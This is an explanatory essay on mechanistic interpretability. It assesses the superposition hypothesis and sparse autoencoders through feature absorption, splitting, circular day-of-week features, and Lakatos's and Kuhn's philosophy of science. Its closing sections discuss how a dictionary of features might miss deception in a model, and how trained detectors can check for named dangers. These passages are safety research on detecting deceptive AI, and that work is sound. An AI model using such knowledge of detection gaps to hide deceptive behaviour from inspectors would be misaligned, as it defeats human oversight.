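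A small example shows why training produces absorption. A layer has two dimensions and two features at right angles. Feature 1 is on for every word that begins with S, and feature 2 is on only for "short". An autoencoder with two latents can describe the activations in two ways:

| Word | Active features | Intended code | Absorbing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another word with S | 1 | General latent at 1 | General latent at 1 |
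| "Short" | 1 and 2 | General latent at 1, specific latent at 1 | Specific latent at 1.41 |

In the absorbing code, the specific latent's atom points halfway between the two feature directions. Both codes rebuild every activation vector exactly, but for "short" the total activation is 2 in the intended code and 1.41 in the absorbing one, so a penalty on total activation favours absorption. A readout with a ReLU can easily produce the absorbing code by subtracting feature 2 from feature 1 to get the general latent.

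This layer has as many dimensions as features, and the features don't overlap. Absorption can therefore occur without superposition, so finding it in a language model is not evidence for or against the hypothesis. The mistake is the auxiliary assumption that the sparsest code is the right one. That assumption fails whenever one feature implies another.

Researchers responded with Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls. Training requires a small group of latents to reconstruct the activations as well as it can alone, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. In the example, suppose the general latent is the only one available to reconstruct the activation for "short". The squared error is 2 if the latent is silent and 1 if it is active at 1. Unless the penalty on activation is very heavy, this reduction of 1 outweighs the 0.59 that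 absorption saves. If the diagnosis was right, nested training should therefore reduce absorption, and Matryoshka autoencoders did show much less of it on tests that used the first letters of words.

Nested training can cause a different error, called hedging, in which correlated features are blended. If "short" makes up a tenth of the S-words in the example, the best single atom for the general latent leans about 6 degrees towards "short". Nested training therefore improves autoencoders but does not guarantee that they recover the true directions.

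### Unexplained activity and missing latents

The unexplained share of the activations should shrink towards zero as dictionaries grow. But even the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left much of the variance unexplained, and they lacked latents for things that Claude had learned about, such as small coffee shops. Olah attributed the missing latents to a vast number of undiscovered rare features, which could also account for the unexplained variance.

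How fast the unexplained part should shrink depends on how rare the missing features are. Suppose that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, that all features are equally strong when active, and that a dictionary with n latents finds the n most common ones. The missing variance then falls roughly as 1/n^(α − 1):

| α | Fall in missing variance when the dictionary doubles | Growth in the dictionary needed to halve it |
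|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7% | About 1,000 times |
| 1.5 | 29% | 4 times |
| 2 | 50% | 2 times |

Nobody knows α for the features of a language model, so a defender can choose a value to fit almost any slow improvement. Even an error that hardly changes as the dictionary doubles would fit a value just above 1. The amendment would be much easier to refute if someone estimated α from small dictionaries and used it to predict the error of a large one. Rare features also probably don't explain all of the error, since a linear formula can predict much of it.

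The amendment does better on missing latents, where it makes a definite prediction. Templeton and colleagues measured how often a concept had to appear in the training text before a dictionary was more likely than not to have a latent for it. For dictionaries of three sizes, this threshold was slightly below one divided by the number of latents that were ever active. A dictionary with ten times as many active latents should therefore have latents for concepts about ten times rarer. Someone could check this with a list of coffee shops whose names appear in the training text at known frequencies.

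However, even a successful check might reveal more about the text than about Claude, because any method that sorts activations into groups will probably give rarer things their own group when it has more groups to use. Smith's rival explanation is that Claude may have tacit knowledge of a café without having a direction for it. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to delete the new latent's direction and see whether Claude lost its knowledge of that café but kept its knowledge of others.

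### Days of the week on a circle

Researchers had mostly assumed that each feature has one dimension, so it can vary only in strength. Engels, Michaud and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find exceptions in two language models (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2025). They grouped atoms that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2 small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle, in the right order. In the larger Mistral 7B, the days and months did too.

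A circle in a two-dimensional plot may not be a single feature, since any two ordinary features can be plotted on a plane. Engels and colleagues therefore defined when a feature with several dimensions reduces to simpler ones. It reduces if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates are independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or if it splits into parts that are never active together, as the breeds of a dog might be. A circle's coordinates are not independent, because knowing one narrows the other to two values.

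Real data meet neither condition perfectly, so the researchers used two scores. The first is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other under any rotation. For the days of the week it was 0.95 bits, where 0 would mean independent coordinates. The second is the largest share of points that fit into a thin band around zero, which is high when a feature is a mixture of separate parts. For the days it was 47.5%. Neither score has a natural cut-off, but the days, months and years were among the groups in GPT-2 that looked hardest to reduce.

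Engels and colleagues amended the superposition hypothesis to allow features with a few dimensions each. In their version, an activation vector is a sum of many sparse features, which occupy small subspaces that are nearly perpendicular to one another. They call this stricter than the original, because any feature with several dimensions can be written as a sum of one-dimensional ones. By that reasoning, the circle did not contradict the original version, which could treat each axis of the plane as a separate feature.

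But Elhage and colleagues also wanted features whose meaning does not depend on the values of other features. The axes of the circle don't meet this condition. If Monday is at the top, Tuesday and Sunday are at the same height, and only the horizontal coordinate distinguishes them. The amended hypothesis therefore allows a kind of representation that this condition ruled out, but adds the requirement that features be irreducible.

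The idea behind the amendment was part of the programme before anyone observed the circles, so it was not invented to explain them. The main text of the 2022 paper refers to an appendix called "What about Multidimensional Features?", which raises the possibility of such features but does not predict that days would form a circle.

The amendment also led to a new prediction. If the circle is a single unit, a model should use it to work out, for example, which day is two days after Monday, and changing the activations within the circle's plane should change the answer. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B supported this, and in Mistral the circle also seemed to represent time as continuous. The result was less surprising than the return of Halley's comet, because researchers already knew that small networks use circles when trained on arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a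 clock. But Engels and colleagues believe they were the first to show that a language model uses a circular representation of a concept.

Curved features could also explain some of the splitting. An autoencoder needs two active latents to describe most points on a circle if it has only one atom for each axis. The penalty on active latents encourages it to place many atoms around the circle and use whichever is nearest. If the activations are spread evenly, a single active atom leaves the following share of their squared length unexplained:

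| Atoms spaced evenly around the circle | Share unexplained |
|---|---|
| 7 | 6.5% |
| 14 | 1.7% |
| 28 | 0.4% |

The error never reaches zero, so adding atoms to the dictionary can always reduce it further. This predicts that when latents split, each new one falls between two neighbours and the whole set forms a closed loop. A hierarchy of general and specific features would split in a different pattern. If the features were seven distinct days with nothing between them, splitting should stop at seven.

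### Two readings of the same circle

The programme can also explain the circle as seven simple features that share a plane because the model has too few dimensions to give each its own direction. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, described earlier, reported a similar result in a narrow toy network, where 12 features with month-like correlations formed a circle. The circle of days might therefore be one irreducible feature or seven compressed ones. Seven nearly perpendicular directions would have fitted the original hypothesis. Because the theory can accept all three findings, it gains little support from any of them.

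The two readings of the circle imply different results in wider models. In the toy network, pairs of opposite directions replaced the circle when the layer had six or more dimensions. If the days of the week are compressed into a plane for lack of room, they should likewise spread out of it in a model with more room, whereas an irreducible circle should stay flat. Days form circles in both GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, and Mistral 7B, which has 4,096. This is slight evidence for an irreducible feature, but Mistral has also learned much more, so it may be just as short of room.

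A similar choice arises for character counting. To decide where to break a line of text, Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks how many characters the line already contains, and its activations move along a curve as the count rises. "When Models Manipulate Manifolds" describes this curve both as a family of separate features, each active over a range of counts, and as a single feature that bends through several dimensions. If both descriptions are equally good, the curve can add either one feature or a whole family to the model's total number of features.

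Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models, has built methods that search for small subspaces instead of single directions. It reports that most concepts in the vision models it tested have more than one dimension. However, a method that searches for subspaces may find them even where single directions would have been enough. Testing it on artificial data with known one-dimensional features would show how often this happens.

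### Why features lie where they do

If a network arranged its features only to limit interference, their exact positions would not mean much. Two random directions in GPT-2 small typically overlap by about 0.04. The seven days of the week, if spaced evenly around a circle, would each overlap with their neighbours by 0.62, far more than a lack of space would require. Jake Mendel argued in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024) that such patterns are probably common and that the hypothesis does not explain them.

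Mendel asks what it would take to explain an activation space to someone else. One could give them a list of 100 million features with clear descriptions, and add that each activation vector is a sum of the relevant features' directions. According to the hypothesis, they could then assign the features any nearly perpendicular directions and get a space that works equally well. Mendel expects this to fail, because the network depends on the specific directions its features have. Giving them the autoencoder's full table of atoms would fix the problem, but that table is as hard to understand as the network's weights.

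Besides the circles, Mendel cites splitting and researchers' flat maps of feature directions, which place similar directions close together. These maps are full of structure. If descriptions of the features captured everything important, whatever they left out should look random.

This argument needs a qualification, which Mendel partly makes. The 2022 toy model already showed that correlated features are not placed at random, so a defender of the hypothesis can add the correlations to the list of features. Later work on helpful interference made this amendment more precise by predicting which words should cluster and when, and toy networks confirmed the predictions. But correlations can't explain why the cities formed a map in the network that learned directions between American cities, since no pair of cities appeared more than once.

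It is also unclear how common such structure is. The team that found the circles looked at about 2,000 groups of atoms from Mistral 7B, and only the days and months were clearly interesting. The team acknowledged that its methods might have missed other shapes. Mendel had already suggested something similar, noting that circles are easy to see because they are flat and that earlier work on arithmetic had taught people to look for them. It is plausible either that such structure is rare or that the methods missed it, and testing them on known hidden shapes would help to decide between these explanations.

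According to Mendel, researchers may need a separate explanation for each shape, a general theory of arrangement that builds on superposition, or a new theory that replaces superposition. To show why a replacement might be needed, Mendel imagines a space in which the distance between two sentences always matches how much they differ in meaning. As in the earlier example of bushes, houses and firs, a sparse autoencoder would find clusters and appear to work well, even though the space was built from distances and not from a list of features. Better reconstructions would make such alternatives less plausible, so Mendel thinks the argument is strongest against current autoencoders.

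### The same history in Kuhn's terms

Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, tells much of this history using Thomas Kuhn's ideas. Kuhn held that scientists normally solve puzzles within a shared framework, or paradigm. When enough puzzles resist solution, the field enters a crisis and may eventually adopt a new paradigm. Sharkey argues that mechanistic interpretability already has a paradigm, because it took most of its concepts and methods, including sparse coding, from neuroscience. Many people consider the field too young to have one.

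Sharkey divides the field's history into waves. The first, from about 2012 to 2021, studied individual neurons and ran into trouble when many of them proved polysemantic. The second began in 2022. It explained polysemanticity by superposition and used sparse autoencoders as its tool. Sharkey thinks this second wave entered a crisis in 2025. The unsolved problems he lists for it include splitting, absorption, missing features, features with several dimensions, unexplained geometry and the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature.

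A 2025 report by Lewis Smith and others at Google DeepMind, which found sparse autoencoders disappointing in practical tasks, was the final straw for Sharkey. Such a result could well make researchers change direction, so it could count towards a crisis in Kuhn's sense. It matters less by Lakatos's standard, because the superposition hypothesis does not predict that autoencoders will be useful. Absorption has also frustrated researchers, but it too matters less by Lakatos's standard, because it can occur in a layer that has no superposition.

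Researchers' optimism can also change faster than the evidence. In July 2024, Olah wrote in Anthropic's updates that a year earlier he would have called superposition the most important open problem, which suggests he thought the field had made progress on it. Within a year, Sharkey described a crisis, though he presents his account as partly subjective and notes that good work continues within the second wave.

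Sharkey hopes for a third wave based on parameter decomposition, an approach he and his colleagues are developing that splits a network's weights into mechanisms. A feature would then be whatever property of the input activates a particular mechanism. Because the mechanisms have to add up to the original weights, researchers could not split them without limit, and none could be missing altogether. On this account, the days of the week lie on a circle because some mechanism depends on that arrangement.

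These answers are attractive, but they explain observations that were already known, and Lakatos would also want a surprising prediction that came true. Sharkey acknowledges that the methods are not yet reliable enough to show that they resolve the problems in practice. They can also give misleading results, as an early version did with the small network meant to compute 100 functions.

### Normal science or excuses

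The best defence of the programme is that all sciences revise auxiliary assumptions, and that the superposition hypothesis is young. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, and Lakatos thought they were right to keep the theory until Einstein offered a better one. Some anomalies about autoencoders have also had clean solutions. One that Sharkey mentions is shrinkage, the tendency of latents to be too weak. If a latent should have strength f, and training minimises the squared error plus a penalty of λ times the latent's strength c, the best value is

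c = f − λ/2

The latent is therefore too low by λ/2 whenever f exceeds λ/2. This diagnosis implies that autoencoders that limit the number of active latents, instead of penalising their strength, should avoid the problem. Researchers built such autoencoders, and the design is now standard.

The defence is convincing for shrinkage and absorption, where researchers found the fault and fixed it. But those fixes improved autoencoders, which are the programme's instruments, and a programme can improve its instruments for years without exposing its hard core, here the superposition hypothesis, to refutation.

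Some of the amendments also revise the estimated number of features in opposite directions, and the hypothesis is about that number. To explain splitting, researchers treat many latents as parts of one feature, so there may be far fewer features than latents. To explain missing latents, they propose a hundred times more features than any dictionary has found. Both explanations could be right about different parts of a model, but together they allow a dictionary with millions of latents to count as evidence for almost any number of features.

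The table gives a verdict on each amendment by Lakatos's standard.

| Observation | Amendment | New prediction and its fate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents split | Features come in families | Similar directions within a family: true, but clustering implies it too | Degenerating so far |
| Latents fall silent | The sparsest code can be wrong | Nested training reduces absorption: confirmed | Progressive for autoencoders, irrelevant to superposition |
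| Error remains | The missing features are rare | No rate of improvement fixed in advance | Degenerating |
| Known facts lack latents | Larger dictionaries will find them | Rarer concepts appear as dictionaries grow: supported, but clustering may imply it too | Undecided |
| Days form a circle | Features can have several dimensions | Models compute with the circle: supported by interventions | Progressive, but a weak test of superposition |
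| Positions carry meaning | Correlations shape the arrangement | Clusters follow correlations and width: confirmed in toy networks | Progressive in toy networks, open in language models |

Lakatos allowed degenerating programmes to recover, and the verdict on reconstruction error would be among the easiest to overturn. Researchers could measure the error of dictionaries with up to a million latents, then publish the best-fitting value of α and the error they expect at 30 million. They should make the same kind of forecast for a method that only sorts activations into clusters. If the larger dictionary's error matched the first forecast and not the second, rare features would no longer be just an after-the-fact explanation of the error.

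## Testable claim or framework for description

Researchers have changed many of their assumptions about features and autoencoders, but no result has forced them to give up the central claim that layers hold more features than they have dimensions. Whether this is a problem depends on what kind of claim it is. Realists hold that a trained network has a definite set of superposed features, whether or not present tools can find them. Pragmatists treat a sparse decomposition as a description and judge it by what it lets people predict or change. Others see superposition as a framework that nobody can test directly, but that yields testable models once someone specifies the features, the readout and the required accuracy.

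### Features as real parts of a network

Hilary Putnam defended scientific realism by arguing that theories about electrons predict new phenomena so well that their success would be a miracle if nothing like electrons existed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this "no miracles" argument to neural networks in two ways. First, a trained network makes accurate predictions about data it has never seen, so its internal variables probably correspond to things in the world. Second, if a researcher's explanation correctly predicts the network's activations at every layer, including after interventions, it probably describes the variables the network actually uses. They conclude that we should be realists about features, and that each network has a single ideal explanation.

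They also adopt Jacqueline Harding's test for when a pattern of activations represents a property. A readout must be able to recover the property from the pattern. Removing that information must make the network worse at its task. And inserting the pattern when the input lacks the property must make the network treat the input as if it had it. This gives realists a standard for features that isn't defined in terms of dictionaries.

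The argument supports less than a realist about superposition needs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't assume that features are directions, let alone that they outnumber dimensions. The argument also depends on how common wrong explanations are. Suppose that one candidate explanation in a thousand is right, that right ones always pass a test and that wrong ones pass it 5% of the time. Then only about 2% of the candidates that pass are right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi know that older versions of the argument ignored how common wrong explanations are, and they cite a version that avoids this mistake. But the mistake is a serious danger when evaluating sparse autoencoders, because wrong dictionaries are plentiful and many of them score well.

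Better evidence for realism comes from features that reappear when training is repeated. Shi and colleagues describe work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in an independent training run. The latents that reappeared carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The other latents had weak effects but were concentrated in small subspaces that did reappear. Different runs may therefore learn the same subspace but different directions within it. These results support realism about some latents and some subspaces, but not about every latent in a dictionary.

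### Descriptions judged by their use

Paulo and Belrose took the pragmatic view of sparse autoencoders when they found that those trained with different random seeds learned different latents. Sharkey and colleagues left open whether the same view is right for the assumptions behind dictionary learning in general. The view is attractive mainly because we can measure usefulness without knowing how many features a network has.

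Shi and colleagues review an experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise people's professions from the activations of a small Pythia model, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. They found 67 latents that influenced the classifier, and a person judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. Deleting those 55 raised accuracy on the group it classified least accurately from 24.4% to 76.0%, while deleting 55 latents at random left it at 24.4%. The person's judgments were good enough to remove most of the bias, whether or not the latents were the network's own units.

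However, sparse autoencoders can also fail by this standard. One benchmark compared ways of making Gemma 2 models write about a chosen concept while still following instructions fluently, on a scale from 0 to 2. Asking in the prompt scored 0.894. Steering along the average difference in activations between texts with and without the concept, which needs no dictionary, scored 0.239, and steering with autoencoder latents scored 0.165. Later work got much better results by choosing the latents more carefully, but still not as good as prompting.

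Neither result is strong evidence for or against superposition, since interventions also work on features at right angles to each other and poor steering could result from a flawed dictionary. A pragmatist can consistently accept this, but then has reason to say only that some dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions are useful, not that language models are in superposition.

### A framework that needs filling in

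Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, predicts the orbits of the planets only when combined with a law that specifies the forces, such as the inverse-square law of gravity. If those predictions fail, a physicist can attribute the failure to the law of gravity and keep the second law.

On the framework view, superposition works in a similar way. Shi and colleagues' definition applies only after someone specifies a list of features, a kind of readout, a range of inputs and a tolerance. Most of the risky predictions in this field came from models that specify such details. For example, Liu and colleagues derived a scaling exponent by treating tokens as features. A wrong exponent would have counted against their model, but they could then have tried another list of features.

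Shi and colleagues' review of the field's open questions also fits this view. They assessed fifty questions and concluded that three needed a more definite target before anyone could answer them. One was how many features a model has, and another was whether a test could certify, from activations alone, that a layer holds more features than dimensions. A realist would expect both questions to have plain answers.

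The framework view has more trouble with explanation. Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition as a cause of polysemantic neurons, and a way of describing activations can't cause anything. If neurons respond to unrelated things because the network has too few neurons, that shortage must be a fact about the network. Someone who holds the framework view can accept this for a particular network and list of features, but the explanation then depends on claims about that network and those features, which have to be tested.

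### Is "this layer is in superposition" falsifiable?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by four requirements. An explanation must concern the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to real entities, trace a chain of causes without gaps, and be falsifiable, by which they mean that it yields testable predictions. The second requirement excludes a strict pragmatist. Their example is the explanation that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. This gives a chain of causes, but it fails because there is no aether. If latents are only convenient descriptions, explanations that rely on them fail for the same reason.

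Whether a claim about superposition is falsifiable depends on how much the researcher has fixed.

| What the researcher fixes | What would confirm the claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the layer | Any suitable list of features | Nothing, in practice |
| The features, inputs, accuracy and kind of readout | One readout that recovers more features than dimensions | A proof that no permitted readout does |
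| The same, plus the exact readout | Success on new inputs | Failure on new inputs |
| The same, plus the side effects of changing each feature | The predicted side effects | Different side effects |

"This layer is in superposition" belongs in the first row, so it doesn't meet the requirement by itself, but the claims in the last two rows do. Those are also the kind of claim Ayonrinde and Jaburi mean, because explaining a network's behaviour requires saying which features do what.

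But falsifiability is an easy standard to meet. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate sparse autoencoders as falsifiable, but they rate simple clustering of activations as falsifiable too, since anyone can check how well the clusters predict the network's behaviour. They therefore add further standards, including precision, which is the average log probability that an explanation would give to the observations if it were true.

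Suppose a researcher pushes one feature and records which of 100 unrelated features it disturbs most. The bare claim of superposition gives no reason to favour any of them, so each has a probability of 1%, and the precision is about −6.6 bits. A model with measured overlaps might give one named feature 80% and split the other 20% among the rest, for a precision of about −2 bits. Because the model favours one feature, it can gain a lot of support or lose some. The result is 80 times as likely under the model as under the bare claim if the named feature is disturbed most, and about five times less likely if another feature is.

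Another standard comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that a good explanation is hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi score an explanation by subtracting its complexity from the logarithm of its accuracy, and they call it hard to vary if every small change lowers the score. They doubt that explanations from sparse autoencoders always meet this standard. Some latents hardly affect the network's behaviour, so a researcher can change their strengths freely. Researchers also enlarge dictionaries without a clear reason. They can likewise rescue the general claim of superposition by adding more features.

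### Superposition as a paradigm

A framework can be good without being falsifiable. One interpretability researcher rated superposition out of 5 on three criteria for a good paradigm, drawn from Thomas Kuhn's work. The researcher gave it 3 for the evidence supporting it, 4 for applying to many different cases, and 5 for being easy to build on. The score for evidence was low because polysemantic neurons have other possible causes, toy models differ from language models, and sparse autoencoders may only be finding clusters.

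A mathematical description of transformers that splits their computation into separate paths received the highest marks, 4.5, 5 and 5. Researchers derived it from the design of the network, so most of it could hardly be false. It is useful because it helps people decide what to measure. The superposition hypothesis could be useful in the same way, but a derivation can't provide the evidence for it, because superposition depends on what training produces.

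The scores also seem inconsistent. The linear representation hypothesis got only 2 for being easy to build on, while superposition got 5. The 2 was given because the hypothesis rarely predicts which properties will be linear, and a failed search has too many possible explanations. Superposition as usually stated has the same weakness, because it assumes that features are directions. Its 5 reflects how much work it has inspired, notably sparse autoencoders, but a wrong hypothesis can also inspire a lot of work.

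### Two verdicts that seem to disagree

In September 2026, Shi and colleagues listed as open the question of whether superposition is a true description of trained models or just a useful one. *Case Study*, a page from an online framework for judging interpretability claims, gives superposition a pass on falsifiability. It bases this on three predictions for toy models:

- With more features than dimensions, the feature directions should be nearly perpendicular.
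- Interference should be proportional to how often features occur together.
- As features increasingly outnumber dimensions, they should move from having their own neurons to sharing them.

These predictions can fail. Read literally, the first one did, because the arrows in Elhage and colleagues' pentagon are far from perpendicular. If the second is about overlap, it failed too, since features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions. The third leaves out sparsity, which also affected how many features the toy network stored. These results contradicted assumptions about how the network would store features in superposition, but nobody gave up superposition itself, and rightly so, because the network did store five features in two dimensions.

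The two verdicts are compatible because one is about whether the hypothesis has testable consequences in small networks that researchers build themselves, and the other is about whether it is true of networks trained on real data. *Case Study* also rates the claims about real models no higher than "Proposed" or "Causally suggestive", and notes that a dictionary with more latents than neurons might simply be too large. Shi and colleagues base their verdict on the fact that no one has reported a packing degree for the trained networks they surveyed. Even a reported packing degree would settle the question only for the chosen list of features. The answer could differ for each list, so "open" may be too simple a description.

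### Two dictionaries that predict the same behaviour

The hardest case for all three positions is a pair of explanations that work equally well but contradict each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite an example in which two research teams explained how the same model performed an algorithmic task. Both explanations seemed valid, but the mechanisms they proposed were inconsistent.

In the coloured shapes example, the six-atom dictionary of colours and shapes and the nine-atom dictionary of combinations fit the activations equally well, but only the nine-atom dictionary has more features than the layer's six dimensions.

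A realist should say that the two dictionaries only seem equally good because nobody has run the right experiment. Suppose a researcher deletes the colour from the activation vector for a red circle. The six-atom dictionary describes the result as a circle without a colour, but the nine-atom dictionary can't describe it, because any sum of its atoms contains as much colour as shape. Each of its readouts is zero unless both a colour and a shape are present, so all nine now give zero. The network should respond as if there were no object if its later layers work with combinations in this way, but it should still recognise a circle if they read colours and shapes separately.

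The layer has the same activation vectors in both cases, but later layers read nine features from its six dimensions in the first case and six features in the second. Whether the features that a network uses are in superposition therefore depends on both a layer's activations and what later layers do with them.

The experiment could give a misleading result, since a colourless circle never occurs naturally. Shi and colleagues describe a study of image generators in which editing latents pushed 45% to 100% of activations outside their normal range, depending on the autoencoder, and often damaged the images. Later layers might also use both the separate properties and the combinations. But in principle the experiment can show that one of the dictionaries misdescribes this network.

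No experiment could settle some disagreements about superposition. For example, if a network represents the days of the week in a plane, two dictionaries could use different pairs of axes for that plane, and each could describe every point in it and every intervention within it. A realist can reply that the plane is real and the axes are a convention, like measuring longitude from Greenwich. The superposition claim must then compare the layer's width with the total dimensions of the subspaces the network uses, instead of with the number of directions. This revised claim is still factual, and it is more definite than the original.

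Pragmatists can use both dictionaries, since the nine-atom one is convenient for detecting red circles and the six-atom one for changing a colour. This is sensible as long as the dictionaries don't differ in any way that matters. But a pragmatist who wants to predict the effect of deleting a colour has to run the realist's experiment, and will then prefer one dictionary for the same reason as the realist.

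On the framework view, the dictionaries are two models, and the layer is in superposition relative to one but not the other. This is correct, but it doesn't fully resolve the contradiction, because the two models still conflict over the colourless circle. The framework view needs the further condition that a good dictionary contains the features later layers use. With that condition, it differs from realism mainly in how it treats the general claim that networks are in superposition.

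The general standards for good explanations don't reliably break such ties. The hard-to-vary standard only tests small changes to an explanation, so two very different dictionaries can both pass, and description length can favour either dictionary for the coloured shapes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer to turn each explanation into a formal proof that the network reaches a certain accuracy. A better explanation should give a stronger guarantee for the same amount of computation. But nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models, partly because of the noise that superposition adds.

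### What happens to the plan to list every feature

Elhage and colleagues hoped to list all of a model's features and so become confident that it would never deliberately deceive anyone. For a realist, the plan is difficult but has a clear goal, because a complete list exists. If the framework view is right, "all the features" has no definite meaning until someone sets a standard for what counts as a feature, and a list that is complete by one standard could leave out a dangerous feature.

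Suppose red circles are dangerous and an inspector is looking for them. The nine-atom dictionary has an entry for them, but the six-atom dictionary of the same layer has only "red" and "circle", which look harmless. Deception could also lack its own entry, perhaps because it is a combination of what is true, what the listener believes and what the model is steering the listener toward. With ten attributes of three values each, a dictionary of single values has 30 entries, but an inspector would also have to consider 405 pairs and 3,240 triples of values from different attributes. The inspector would need an account of how the network combines the entries. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a related point when they compare cataloguing features to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact.

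Measuring how much of the variance a dictionary explains wouldn't solve this. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which a small share of the variance in a concept's activation vector carried much of its effect on the output, so a dictionary that explains 95% of the variance could still miss much of that effect. Including the right direction isn't always enough either, because in tests on artificial data, some latents matched a known feature's direction but never activated when the feature was present.

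A more modest plan would work on any of the three views. Researchers would name a danger in advance, collect examples, train a detector, check by intervention that the model uses the information the detector relies on, and measure how often the detector misses. If it misses none of 3,000 test cases, its true miss rate on similar cases is probably below 0.1%. The plan doesn't require a dictionary, and dictionaries are usually not the best tool for named concepts. In a comparison covering 500 concepts, detectors trained on labelled examples did better than autoencoder latents.

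With the modest plan, researchers can't find dangers that nobody thought to name, and finding those was a large part of the reason for wanting a complete list. Dictionaries can still suggest candidates for researchers to test one at a time. For example, Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that seemed to respond to deception and power-seeking. But a dictionary search that finds nothing alarming is only weak evidence that the model is safe.
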